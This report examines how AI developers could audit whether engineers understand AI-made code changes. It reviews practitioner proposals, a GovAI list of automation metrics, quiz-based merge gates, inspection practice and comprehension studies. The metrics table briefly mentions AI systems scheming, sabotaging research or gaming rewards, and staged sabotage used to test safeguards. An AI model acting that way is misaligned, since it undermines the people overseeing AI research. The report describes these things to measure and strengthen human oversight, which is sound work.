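# Sampling audits that test engineers' explanations of randomly chosen AI-made changes

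## Who has proposed or tried something like an explanation audit?

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an explanation audit. Working programmers have suggested something close to one, and a few have built small tools that quiz people before their code is merged. Researchers have listed many things an AI developer could measure about its own automation, but the list doesn't include tests of what staff understand. Outside software, inspectors in hospitals and nuclear facilities have long questioned staff about their work, using routines that share some features with the audit.

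### Practitioners' proposals

The nearest proposal appears in a literature review from October 2026, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) gathered what software practitioners had written about cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work on it. They searched blogs, company engineering pages, forums and preprints from early 2025 to September 2026 and found 135 candidate sources, of which 92 passed screening. They then scored each of those from 0 to 10 for authority, evidence, objectivity, currency and purpose, and kept the 76 that scored at least 5. Of these, 58 are practitioner articles and 11 come from companies or vendors.

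A practitioner source listed in the review as GR2 proposes a quarterly audit in which the team would pick out the files that change most often, check which of them came from an AI, and "test whether two engineers can explain each one". Other practitioners propose comprehension scores, which would rate how well team members understand a feature's purpose, its design decisions and how it could be modified. GR8 suggests a stricter rule, that at least one person must fully understand each AI-generated change before it reaches production. GR45 offers an indicator that takes less effort, the proportion of a system's rules whose rationale nobody knows. GR27 is more sceptical, remarking that the available metrics capture "the infrastructure for understanding" and never understanding itself.

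The review by Tavantzis and colleagues shows that practitioners have had the idea, but it doesn't measure how many favour it and contains no results from an audit that anybody ran. The researchers coded statements by interpretation, did not calculate agreement between coders, and deliberately left out how often each theme came up. They ask other researchers to develop and validate measures of individual and team understanding.

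GR2's version would not yield a pass rate either. A team that picks the files with the most churn can infer little about the rest. Any two engineers may explain the code, so the exercise tests whether enough people on the team understand it, and the person responsible for the code may not take part. There is also no answer key, so whoever is listening decides whether an explanation is good enough.

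A practitioner in GR75 insists that nobody should track or report individual scores, and Tavantzis and colleagues agree in their review. They firmly advise organisations that measure comprehension to do so for teams, use the result only to decide where to share knowledge or restructure, and keep it out of performance reviews. They argue that engineers under pressure to look productive will stop admitting what they don't understand if the admission counts against them. An explanation audit's published pass rate fits this advice because it is an aggregate. The assessors' notes are harder to reconcile with it, because an assessor has to question one named engineer about one change.

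### Storey's three kinds of debt

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria and one of the review's nine authors. The number of sources in the review peaked in March 2026, the month after she published a blog post on the subject, so the practitioners' accounts are not wholly independent of hers. (The reviewers did exclude pieces that only restated her position.)

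Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three kinds of debt by location. Technical debt is in the code, where shortcuts make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is in people, and it grows when a team's shared understanding erodes faster than the team rebuilds it. Intent debt is in missing or outdated documents, because nobody wrote down the goals, the constraints or the reasons for a decision. Storey describes a student team she taught that stalled in week eight of a course, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were meant to fit together.

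Storey gives five warning signs of cognitive debt:

- developers become reluctant to modify the system;
- somebody makes a change expecting one result and sees another;
- newcomers take a long or unpredictable time to get up to speed, even with documentation;
- people lose track of who knows what, and consult their AI tools separately instead of each other;
- only one person, or very few, really understands the system, and colleagues worry about what happens if they leave.

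Intent debt has its own signs. The system's behaviour gradually stops matching what its stakeholders believe it does, AI agents need a lot of clarification or produce correct solutions that miss the point, and the few people who knew requirements such as privacy limits or performance budgets forget them.

Most of these signs appear late, after the missing knowledge has already caused problems. Surprise at an unexpected result is the most relevant sign for an audit, because a prediction question can produce it on purpose. The assessor asks what a change will do in a stated case, and then runs it. On intent debt, Storey warns that a team that did not record its reasons at the time may find them impossible to recover later. An assessor would then have no basis for an answer key to questions about why a change took the form it did, and a poor answer would reflect missing records as much as a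 lack of understanding.

Storey's model also gives grounds for objecting to the audit. In her view, cognitive debt belongs to the team, and software has never required any one person to understand a whole system. An audit that questions only the responsible engineer will record a failure when that engineer can't explain a change, even if a colleague could. This is a real weakness of the design. A possible defence is that the engineer has accepted responsibility for this particular change, which is much less to understand than a system. Storey also cites work by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt AI output with little scrutiny grow more confident even when the AI is wrong, which is a reason to test engineers instead of asking them how well they understand.

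### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, approached the problem from the AI developers' side. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Four have no direct bearing on oversight: benchmark scores on AI research tasks (Metric 1), gains in compute efficiency (5), the distribution of compute across activities (12) and the share of research spending that goes to compute (13). The other ten track the capacity for oversight, the amount of oversight a developer achieves, or the amount it needs, which the paper calls demand.

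| Metric | What it records | Aspect of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Human and AI comparison trials | Performance of human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on research tasks | Demand |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts by an AI system that the developer's safeguards catch | Capacity |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies and abilities to scheme, sabotage or game rewards in tests | Demand |
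| 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how they use AI and how much it speeds them up | Capacity |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and what oversight people exercised | Achieved, demand |
| 8. Researcher time | Share of working time per activity, including review of AI output, from tracking software | Achieved |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | Achieved, demand |
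| 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to subvert the work | Demand |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance of researchers | Capacity, achieved |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI systems may take, and the human approval each one needs | Demand |

Metric 9 has the procedure closest to that of an explanation audit. The developer takes randomly selected pull requests (proposed code changes), analyses of experimental data, or logs of how somebody monitored a training run. For each, it records what human review took place, how much AI assisted the reviewer, which defects emerged, how severe they were and when they were found. An explanation audit could use the same sample, but it would need to measure understanding separately, because a change can be free of defects even if nobody at the company understands it, and an engineer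 who understands a change thoroughly may still have missed a bug.

Staff answer questions under only two of the metrics. Under Metric 6, they give their impressions of speed and usefulness. The Metric 7 survey can concern one specific decision, and Chan and colleagues suggest building it into existing sign-offs for training runs, but its questions are about AI's part in the decision and human oversight of it. No metric involves testing whether a staff member understands a particular change. This gap is curious because Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The metrics cover control in some detail but rely on proxies for understanding, such as headcount and seniority.

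The paper rates Metric 9 as the one that takes the most effort among the metrics it recommends to companies for tracking oversight. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in an experimental write-up, and much of the output mixes human and AI work, so a company may need a system for labelling which parts came from an AI. An explanation audit would also need those labels, but it wouldn't need a definition of a defect.

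### Merge gates

Programmers have built tools that quiz people about particular changes. Three of them are merge gates, which block a change from entering the codebase until someone passes an automatic check. All three run on the code-hosting site GitHub and use a language model to write questions about the diff, the record of lines added and removed.

*PR Quiz*, by the programmer dkamm, tests the reviewer. When a reviewer approves a pull request, the tool opens a temporary web page with a multiple-choice quiz. By default, it exempts changes of fewer than 100 lines and skips software-generated files. Commit Comprehension Gate, which its maker IslandBytes describes in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, tests the author instead. It checks the account of whoever replies, so that a teammate or a bot cannot answer for the author, and it generates new questions whenever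 the author adds to the change. *PR Guard* (Mohammad, 2025) also tests the author, but the answers are in free text, and a language model judges whether they show understanding. If they don't, the tool posts the reasons.

| Gate | Who answers | Questions | Attempts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Quiz | The reviewer | Multiple choice, by an OpenAI model | 3 by default, with a 10-minute limit | Software |
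| Commit Comprehension Gate | The author | 3 multiple choice, by Claude | Unlimited; all 3 answers must be right | Software, by matching a stored key |
| PR Guard | The author | 3 open questions, by a language model | Repeated, with no stated limit | A language model |

The makers offer no data on whether their tools improve understanding. IslandBytes asks for reports from anyone who has tried the gate on a real codebase. Mohammad calls PR Guard a first attempt, doubts how well a model can follow complex code, and concedes that an author could have another model answer the questions. Commit Comprehension Gate stores its answer key in the same comment as the questions. The key is hidden from normal view but only encoded, so an author can recover it from the comment's source. An author could also guess, because attempts are unlimited and there would be only 64 combinations to try if each of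 the three questions had four options.

These flaws may be tolerable in a gate, which is meant to make somebody stop and read. But an audit is meant to estimate how much of the AI's work people understand, and a gate's results are nearly useless for that. Every merged change has passed the gate, so the pass rate among merged changes is always 100 per cent, however many attempts each one took. Only first attempts could indicate what people had understood beforehand.

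Gates and audits also differ in coverage. An audit takes a sample, while a gate can cover every pull request above its threshold, which is cheap at IslandBytes' estimate of five to ten cents per pull request. But a gate misses experiments and design decisions that don't arrive as pull requests, and under PR Quiz's defaults it also misses ten-line changes, even important ones. If a gate's model has only the diff, it can generate questions about what the new lines do, but it is badly placed to generate questions about why the team wanted the change or how the lines affect a distant part of the system, the limitation Mohammad worries about. Assessors in an audit can prepare those questions, at a much higher cost per change.

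A group of software architects makes a more general case against enforcement in *Comprehension as an Architectural Characteristic*, an InfoQ article they wrote as the final piece of a training programme. They argue that metrics about people change behaviour once a company enforces them, and that developers could game a gate just to get past it. They would enforce only where gaming is hard or harmless, and monitor everywhere else. For example, they would block pull requests that are too large to review and require a human reviewer after any AI reviewer. They would only monitor the share of approvals with no substantive comment, the spread of reviews across the team, changes to core modules that nobody discussed at the design stage, and the time a new hire needs before contributing to the architecture. They would investigate bad readings but never turn these measures into targets.

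An audit is compatible with that rule as long as nobody's bonus depends on the pass rate. But the architects also hold that no one can measure comprehension directly, only the signs of its decay. Their best example suggests otherwise. While demonstrating a feature to a client, an experienced engineer on one of their teams needed considerable time to figure out how a piece of code worked, though she had shipped it herself a week earlier and it had passed every quality gate. Ten minutes of questions about the code would probably have exposed the problem, whereas review statistics or onboarding times might not have.

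### Hospital tracers and nuclear readiness reviews

Hospital inspectors routinely question staff about a selected piece of their work. In the "tracer" method used by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, a surveyor picks a patient and follows that patient's care through the hospital, reading the record, watching treatment and interviewing the people involved. Under the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* for 2026, surveyors arrive unannounced, with few exceptions. They review a sample of records equal to at least 10 per cent of the average daily number of inpatients, with a minimum of 30 records, or 20 for small general hospitals. The sample must include at least one patient from each nursing unit.

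Within those numbers, surveyors use their judgement to choose patients, and they ask staff on the units to help identify suitable ones. According to the Joint Commission's *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet*, these will probably be patients in high-risk areas, or ones whose diagnosis, age or treatment allows the most thorough look at how the hospital works. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Tracers are also slow. According to *How to Conduct a Mock Tracer*, a Joint Commission primer for hospitals that want to rehearse, each one takes 60 to 90 minutes, sometimes several hours, and tracers take up about 60 per cent of a survey.

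The interviews are short and open-ended. Surveyors start with the staff who work most closely with the patient and ask about the patient's needs, the plan of care and progress towards its goals. For emergency procedures, the guide suggests asking, "If you smelled smoke, what would you do?" Surveyors then check the answers against the records and their own observations. They decide whether the hospital complies with each standard, but don't mark individual interviews. The hospital gets a list of deficiencies that links each finding to the relevant patient record.

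The US Department of Energy (DOE) questions people for a different purpose, to decide whether a nuclear facility may start up or restart. Under the *Minimum Core Requirements* in the 1995 edition of its standard, DOE-STD-3006, reviewers judge whether the "level of knowledge" of operators and support staff is adequate, based on their examinations, the results, and "selected interviews". The requirement doesn't set a number of interviews or call for random selection. Under the next edition, *Planning and Conduct of Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2000), which was replaced in 2010, the team also watches operators carry out equipment checks, dry runs and simulated operations that the team leader requests. A simulated operation is similar to the prediction question, since both test a person's understanding against what happens next.

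Here too, reviewers judge operators' knowledge as adequate or not, rather than giving it a percentage, and record any shortfall as a finding. DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2003), a handbook for team leaders, sorts findings by urgency. Before operations begin, the contractor must fix any pre-start finding and DOE managers must verify the fix. A post-start finding needs only an approved correction plan by then. The handbook requires reviewers to have technical experience in the area they examine and bars anyone who has recently helped run or manage that area of the facility.

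The tracer is closer to an explanation audit than DOE's interviews are, because the surveyor starts with a case and then goes to the people responsible for it. DOE's interviewers ask whether operators know their plant and their duties in general. But DOE adds a consequence, since a serious enough gap in the operators' knowledge keeps the facility shut until the gap is fixed.

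## What counts as understanding a change, and which questions test it?

DOE's reviewers have to decide whether operators know enough to run a nuclear facility. An assessor in an explanation audit similarly decides whether an engineer understands an AI-made change well enough for what the engineer may have to do next. Research on programmers helps less with this than one might expect. Wyrich (2023) complains in *Source Code Comprehension* that hardly any experiments define understanding, so in practice it means whatever the experimenters' tasks measure.

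### What it means to understand code

Wyrich's own definition covers both the attempt to work out what code means and the "degree of accomplishment" in doing so. The degree depends on the developer's goal. Someone looking for a bug forms a different mental model from someone studying the code in detail, and a complete model isn't always worth having. Wyrich also divides the meaning of code into at least three parts: what it does, what it should do, and what its author intended. The author's intention is an awkward concept to apply when an AI system wrote the code. For an audit, the intention that matters is the team's, meaning its reasons for requesting the change and accepting the result.

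A more demanding standard goes back to Naur (1985). *Programming as Theory Building* argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge of how a program handles some part of the world. Naur called this knowledge a "theory", in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and considered documentation secondary to it. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and respond constructively when asked for a modification.

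Naur's best example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A wrote it, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and access to group A for advice. But in several major cases, group B proposed patches that didn't use facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing facilities. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible but had been made useless by their additions.

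This is an anecdote, but it gives a good reason to ask engineers how they would modify a change. Group B was motivated and well informed, and might have done well on questions about the documentation.

Naur also held that nobody can reduce this kind of knowledge to rules or criteria, which would mean that no answer key for the audit can fully capture it. Group A could still recognise a bad answer, so perhaps people who have the theory can judge others without a complete key. But there may be no group A for an AI-made change. If no person ever built up the theory, the assessors have to work it out themselves before they can question anyone.

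### Why engineers' own ratings are not enough

Engineers may not know how well they understand a change, which is a reason to test them rather than just ask them, even though asking would be much less work. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) points out that programmers who work without AI find out quickly when they don't understand some code, because they can't get their own changes to it to work. A reviewer who approves an AI-made change that has passed its automatic tests gets no such warning.

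Spinellis connects this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of the items. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

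The ratings fell, and other researchers later used two of the original studies to estimate the effect at about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49). People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Expertise does not protect much against this either. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil, who found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works.

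One likely cause is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. The wording of a question can encourage this. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. An engineer who says "I understand how the loader works" could mean only that they know how to use it.

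Asking engineers to rate their understanding again after an explanation doesn't solve the problem. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 831 people in total. People who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't explained, such as how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a control group that explained nothing, so rating things twice doesn't fully explain the drop. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence. An engineer who has just explained one change badly might give a low rating to another that they understand well.

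The participants in these studies were not engineers responsible for AI-written code, so the size of the effect may differ for them. AI could make the illusion worse if people mistake what they can easily look up for what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts this but doesn't measure it.

### Five abilities

If self-ratings are inadequate, assessors have to choose tasks instead. Wyrich reports that the few studies comparing common measures of code comprehension overwhelmingly find no correlation between them, so one type of question is a poor substitute for the others. An audit can test whether engineers can predict behaviour in a new case, explain the mechanism, give the rationale and the rejected alternatives, find a planted fault, and say how to modify or undo the change safely.

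In an invented example, an AI system adds a retry rule to the program that loads training data from remote storage in large files called shards. If a read fails, the loader waits one second and tries again, then two seconds, then four. If the third retry fails, it writes the shard's name to a log and moves on.

**Predicting behaviour.** An assessor might ask, "Storage goes down just before the loader tries to read a shard, and comes back five seconds later. Does the loader skip the shard?" If failed reads return immediately, the loader tries at zero, one, three and seven seconds, so the last attempt succeeds and it keeps the shard. A correct answer is evidence that the engineer can work out what the rule does in this case, but the evidence is weak for a yes-or-no question because half of all guesses would be right. Asking when each attempt happens makes guessing much harder.

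Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, used a similar type of question in a study of students who built a website with AI. They showed students a snippet of their own code and asked how the site would change if the snippet changed in a certain way. They also asked students to recall what their code contained, and checked whether the options in these recall questions gave away the answer. Two students who had never seen the code tried 12 questions and got 38 per cent right, when random guessing would have given 50. Assessors could run the same check on any question with fixed options. They shouldn't rely on prediction questions alone, though, because students who had used a coding agent did worse than the comparison group on the study's three other question types but not on the one about changed snippets.

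**Explaining the mechanism.** An auditor could ask, "If a read fails halfway through a shard and the retry succeeds, why doesn't the model train on the first half twice?" Suppose the answer is that the loader releases nothing until it has read the whole shard. An engineer who says so may be connecting a cause in the code to an effect on the training run, or may have memorised the AI system's summary of the change. A follow-up question about something the summary leaves out, such as what happens to the memory that holds the unfinished shard, will often reveal whether the engineer understands the mechanism.

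**Giving the rationale.** An assessor could ask, "Why does the loader skip the shard instead of stopping the run? What else did the team consider?" A good answer would mention that a stopped run leaves expensive chips idle, while a skipped shard slightly changes what the model learns from, showing that the engineer knows the tradeoff. However, a fluent person can make up a plausible reason. Storey recommends decision records, which state what a team decided, why, and what it chose not to do. Assessors could check answers against these records, though she also warns that AI-written documentation can make a team appear to understand something that nobody on it does.

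A better test is to change the circumstances and ask, for example, "If storage failed ten times as often, would you still skip?" Sometimes nobody considered any alternatives, and an engineer who says so has answered correctly. The assessor can then propose an alternative and ask what would be wrong with it.

**Finding a planted fault.** The assessor gives the engineer an altered version in which the loader doesn't reset its retry count when it moves to a new shard. The loader behaves normally at first, but after three retries in total it skips every shard whose first read fails. An engineer who finds this fault can tell the intended behaviour from behaviour that only looks right, which is close to what oversight requires in practice.

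Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested comprehension this way. They made small alterations that still compiled, such as adding one to a number, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. They chose the method because the task stays the same whoever wrote the code, the results are easy to judge, and the same kinds of alteration fit almost any solution. However, careful readers can find many such faults in code they have never seen, so Oertel and colleagues included unseen code as a comparison. An audit without such a comparison should favour faults like the retry count, where each line looks reasonable and only someone who knows the intended behaviour across many shards is likely to object.

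Assessors can also describe a symptom and listen to what the engineer asks. Sieck's *Using Students' Questions to Check for Understanding* describes a study by Art Graesser and Brent Olde in which more than a hundred students thought aloud while troubleshooting six household devices. The kinds of question they asked about a faulty device revealed whether they understood it. If an assessor says that the loader is skipping too many shards, an engineer who asks whether the problem gets worse over time is asking the right kind of question.

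**Modifying or undoing the change.** An auditor might ask, "You have to withdraw the retry rule halfway through a run. What do you do about the shards it has already skipped?" The engineer could feed them back in from the log, or accept the loss and record it. Either answer shows they know that restoring the old code won't reverse all of the change's effects. "I'd revert it and rerun the tests" would fit any change, so it should get no credit by itself.

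Assessors could instead ask for a working modification, as Balepur and colleagues did when they gave students 20 minutes to add features to their websites. This is harder to bluff, but it takes longer, and the result also depends on how good the original code was.

### Questions about experiments and design decisions

The same abilities apply to work that isn't mainly code, although the questions are different. Suppose an AI system trains small models on two versions of a dataset, one with a stricter quality filter. It does three runs with each version, finds that the models trained on the stricter one score higher on a benchmark, and recommends that version.

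Suppose also that an AI system has chosen a learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step adjusts the model, and the schedule sets how the rate varies over a run. In this 100,000-step run, the rate rises for the first 2,000 steps, stays at its peak, then falls steadily to zero over the last 10,000.

| Ability | The filter experiment | The learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|
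| Prediction | If you compare the last saved copy of each model instead of the best one, does the strict filter still win? | At step 80,000, the team extends the run to 120,000 steps. What is the rate at step 95,000? |
| Mechanism | Which result would have changed the conclusion? | Why would the model's error drop faster once the rate starts to fall? |
| Rationale | Why three runs each, and why did both models train on the same amount of text? | Why hold the rate steady instead of lowering it gradually throughout? |
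| Planted fault | In this version of the write-up, something makes the comparison unfair. What is it? | In this version, the rate rises from zero again whenever the run restarts after a crash. What is wrong, and how would you notice? |
| Modification or reversal | The strict filter turns out to have removed most non-English text. Which later decisions do you reopen? | The rate has begun to fall, and the team now wants a longer run. Where do you restart? |

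For an experiment, the mechanism that matters most is the reasoning from the data to the conclusion. Someone who can't name a result that would have changed the conclusion probably doesn't know what the experiment tested. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) makes the related argument that preregistration, in which scientists commit to their predictions and analysis before they see the data, helps expose illusions of understanding. An assessor who waits until after the experiment to ask which result would have changed the conclusion gets weaker evidence, because an engineer who knows the result can easily make up a condition that it satisfies. If the team wrote down its criteria beforehand, the assessor can compare the engineer's answer with them.

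Prediction questions are also harder to set for experiments. Checking an answer may require training another model, so assessors should prefer cases they can settle by rerunning the analysis. Questions about the schedule are easier to check, because a short script can calculate the rate at any step. With the longer run, the rate starts to fall at step 108,000, so it is still at its peak at step 95,000. An engineer who has memorised the original schedule will say that the rate has already halved by then.

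The mechanism question about the schedule has a different problem, because even researchers have only a partial explanation. The usual account is that smaller steps let the model settle where larger ones kept overshooting. An answer key shouldn't require more than researchers know, and it should give credit to an engineer who says what remains unexplained.

### Is there a minimum?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who oversees AI work needs a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which they can approve the work but not meaningfully govern it. The threshold consists of three capacities: verification (spotting unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent output), reconstruction (rebuilding the reasoning without an automated summary), and boundary awareness (recognising when to stop and escalate). In their view, strength in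 one doesn't make up for weakness in another. That would count against averaging an engineer's answers into a single score.

The paper proposes four checks for software engineers, all without AI assistance. They are easy to apply to the retry rule:

| Check | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Walkthrough based on invariants (conditions that must always hold) | What must be true of the retry count each time the loader opens a new shard, and which step ensures it? |
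| Diagnosis of an injected bug | This version skips more shards as the run goes on. Why? |
| Extension that starts from the rationale | Explain why the loader skips shards, then add a limit on how many it may skip. |
| Causal tracing after an incident | A finished run missed 4 per cent of its data. How could this rule have caused that? |

These questions cover most of the five abilities. None is a prediction question, though Lin and colleagues recommend short counterfactual questions as part of everyday work with AI. None clearly tests boundary awareness either, even though their equivalent list for healthcare includes deciding when to escalate on incomplete evidence. An assessor could easily add a question that does, such as "How many skipped shards would make you stop the run, and whom would you tell?" It would fit well beside the question about undoing the change.

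Two parts of the proposal are harder to turn into questions. One is verification, which Lin and colleagues describe as including a disposition to challenge what the AI produces. If an assessor tells an engineer that the code contains a fault, the question no longer tests whether the engineer would have looked for one unprompted. Mixing in some unaltered versions, without saying which they are, would help a little, but an engineer in an interview will still be more alert than one approving their tenth change of the day.

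Lin and colleagues also don't say where the threshold lies for any job, and they leave it to future research to classify precisely what understanding oversight requires. They claim that oversight often collapses at a certain point instead of declining gradually, but they support this with argument and citations, not measurements. If the decline is gradual, there is no natural pass mark. Wyrich treats comprehension as a spectrum and warns that researchers lose information when they reduce it to a yes or no. Lin and colleagues' paper is a good source of questions, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a pass.

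### How much detail to require

A standard that required engineers to know every line would unfairly fail nearly everyone, because experienced programmers rarely work that way. Wyrich cites research by Koenemann and Robertson, who found that developers study only the parts of a program that their task requires. Lin and colleagues likewise don't expect engineers to memorise syntax. To use a storage library properly, an engineer needs to know that a read returns either the whole file or an error, but not how the library ensures this.

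But a standard can also be too lenient. If engineers only need to know what a change is for, they can pass by repeating the AI system's description of it, and the pass rate will mostly measure whether they read the description. A 1987 study by Littman and colleagues, which Wyrich also describes, provides some evidence about which details matter. Some programmers in the study traced how data moved between the parts of a program, while others looked only at what seemed relevant to their task. Those who traced it systematically learned how the parts interacted as well as what each one did, and were more successful at modifying the program. An engineer who may have to repair a change should therefore know how it interacts with the rest of the program, even if they couldn't reproduce the code.

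A reasonable rule is to require the mechanism of whatever the change itself alters, and only the guarantees of whatever it relies on. The standard could then vary by kind of change:

| Kind of change | What the engineer should know | What they needn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A chart or report for internal use | Where the data come from and how to check the output | How the drawing code works |
| A call to an existing component | What the component guarantees and what happens when it fails | How it works inside |
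| New logic that affects training | Each step that alters the data or the model, how it could fail unnoticed, and how to undo it | Exact syntax and the workings of standard libraries |
| An experiment | What it compared, how the analysis reached the conclusion, and what would overturn it | The details of training code that all the runs share |
| A design decision | The reasons, the serious alternatives, and when to reconsider | Full derivations of standard methods |

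How strictly an audit tests understanding of a change should depend more on how easily people would notice a failure than on the length of the change. If a chart is wrong, someone will probably see it and redraw it. A loader may silently drop data weeks before anybody looks, so ten lines of retry logic in a loader can deserve a stricter standard than a thousand lines of plotting code.

The rule has a loophole, because an engineer can safely rely on a component's guarantee only if somebody else understands the component. That was often a fair assumption when people wrote most components. But if AI systems wrote both the loader and the storage library, and nobody is answerable for the library, every engineer who calls it could pass even though nobody at the company understands how it works. The developer should check that a component has its own responsible engineer, and that AI-made changes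 to it are in the sampling frame (the list from which the assessors draw their sample), before accepting "I know what it guarantees" as an answer.

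## How well do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

Five experiments from 2026 offer some guidance on how many engineers are likely to meet an audit's standard. In all five, people who had relied on AI scored lower on a test of understanding than people who had done more of the work themselves, with average gaps of about 6 to 18 percentage points. But most of the participants were students working on small programs, and nearly all the tests came within minutes of the work, so the results don't apply directly to staff at an AI developer.

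### Self-written, AI-assisted and unfamiliar code

The fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues allows the most direct comparison, because the same 35 students, academics and professional developers worked with all three kinds of code. Each got three short Java problems: removing the final line break from a piece of text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one problem alone and one with a chat assistant, and for the third they only read the description. Both of their solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four faults in each and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem.

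Participants found 88.5 per cent of the faults in self-written code, 80 per cent in AI-assisted code and 66.9 per cent in unseen code. After adjustment for the task, the order and the participants' experience, the estimated time per fault was 32.5, 41.6 and 87.2 seconds respectively. The raw averages were longer, at 37, 60 and 109 seconds, partly because a few people were very slow. The difference in fault-finding speed between self-written and AI-assisted code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). For programs this small, working with an assistant gave people much of the understanding they would have gained by writing the code, and it cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15.

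Some of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the faults they found in self-written code, but for only 34 per cent of those they found in AI-assisted code. An engineer audited weeks after a change would probably have lost some of the benefit of memory, whoever wrote the code.

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) used larger tasks, such as building a gift-list application or adding features to a Snake game. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each participant's code. Participants had 20 minutes to write their answers, and could look at the code but not use AI or the web.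 The researchers threw out 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless and marked each answer right or wrong.

The median score was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without. The odds of a correct answer were 0.58 times as high with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the results, was 0.38 to 0.91. Since most answers were right in both conditions, the chance of answering correctly was only about 6 percentage points lower with AI (interval 1 to 11). Martin-Lopez and colleagues point out that with so many perfect scores, the test may have missed part of the difference.

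The results behind the average also varied a lot. Bachelor's students averaged 82 per cent with AI and 85 without. Master's students who had to write a set of automatic tests from scratch averaged 55 per cent with AI and 93 without. Only 12 students did that task, so the figures are rough, but it was also the task on which AI helped most with the work itself. Understanding may suffer most where AI is most useful, which would be a problem for a company with very good AI systems.

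The likelier cause of the loss is that people who accept code learn less about it than people who write it. The findings above don't show that AI-assisted code is itself harder to understand. In an experiment described in *Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg and colleagues, some developers added a feature to a Java system, with or without AI, and other developers then extended the result without AI. According to Martin-Lopez and colleagues, the experiment had 151 participants, and there were no consistent signs that the AI-assisted code was less maintainable.

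### Which questions show the loss

Balepur and colleagues tested four types of question on 54 computer science students, each of whom had built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had only a chatbot that helped with syntax and offered generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. While answering, students could see only the code that the researchers showed them.

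| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names and identifiers that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick out your own code from two equivalent snippets | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% |
| Say how the website would change if the snippet changed | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the paired snippets, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. They were also much worse than chatbot users at saying what parts of it were for, which is more worrying for an audit. Yet the two groups did equally well at predicting what would happen if the code changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the site behaved. The first explanation fits poorly, because chatbot users found the prediction questions harder than those about purpose. Another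 possible explanation is that someone who knows web programming could work out some of the answers from the snippet alone. In one question, the code looks up a page element by its identifier, and the student has to say what happens if the identifier changes. To test knowledge of a particular change, a prediction question should have an answer that depends on something that isn't on the screen.

The groups of students also did not clearly differ in how well they extended their websites, because two effects cancelled out. In a statistical model of the results, the agent users' better starting code raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, and their poorer understanding lowered them by about 20.

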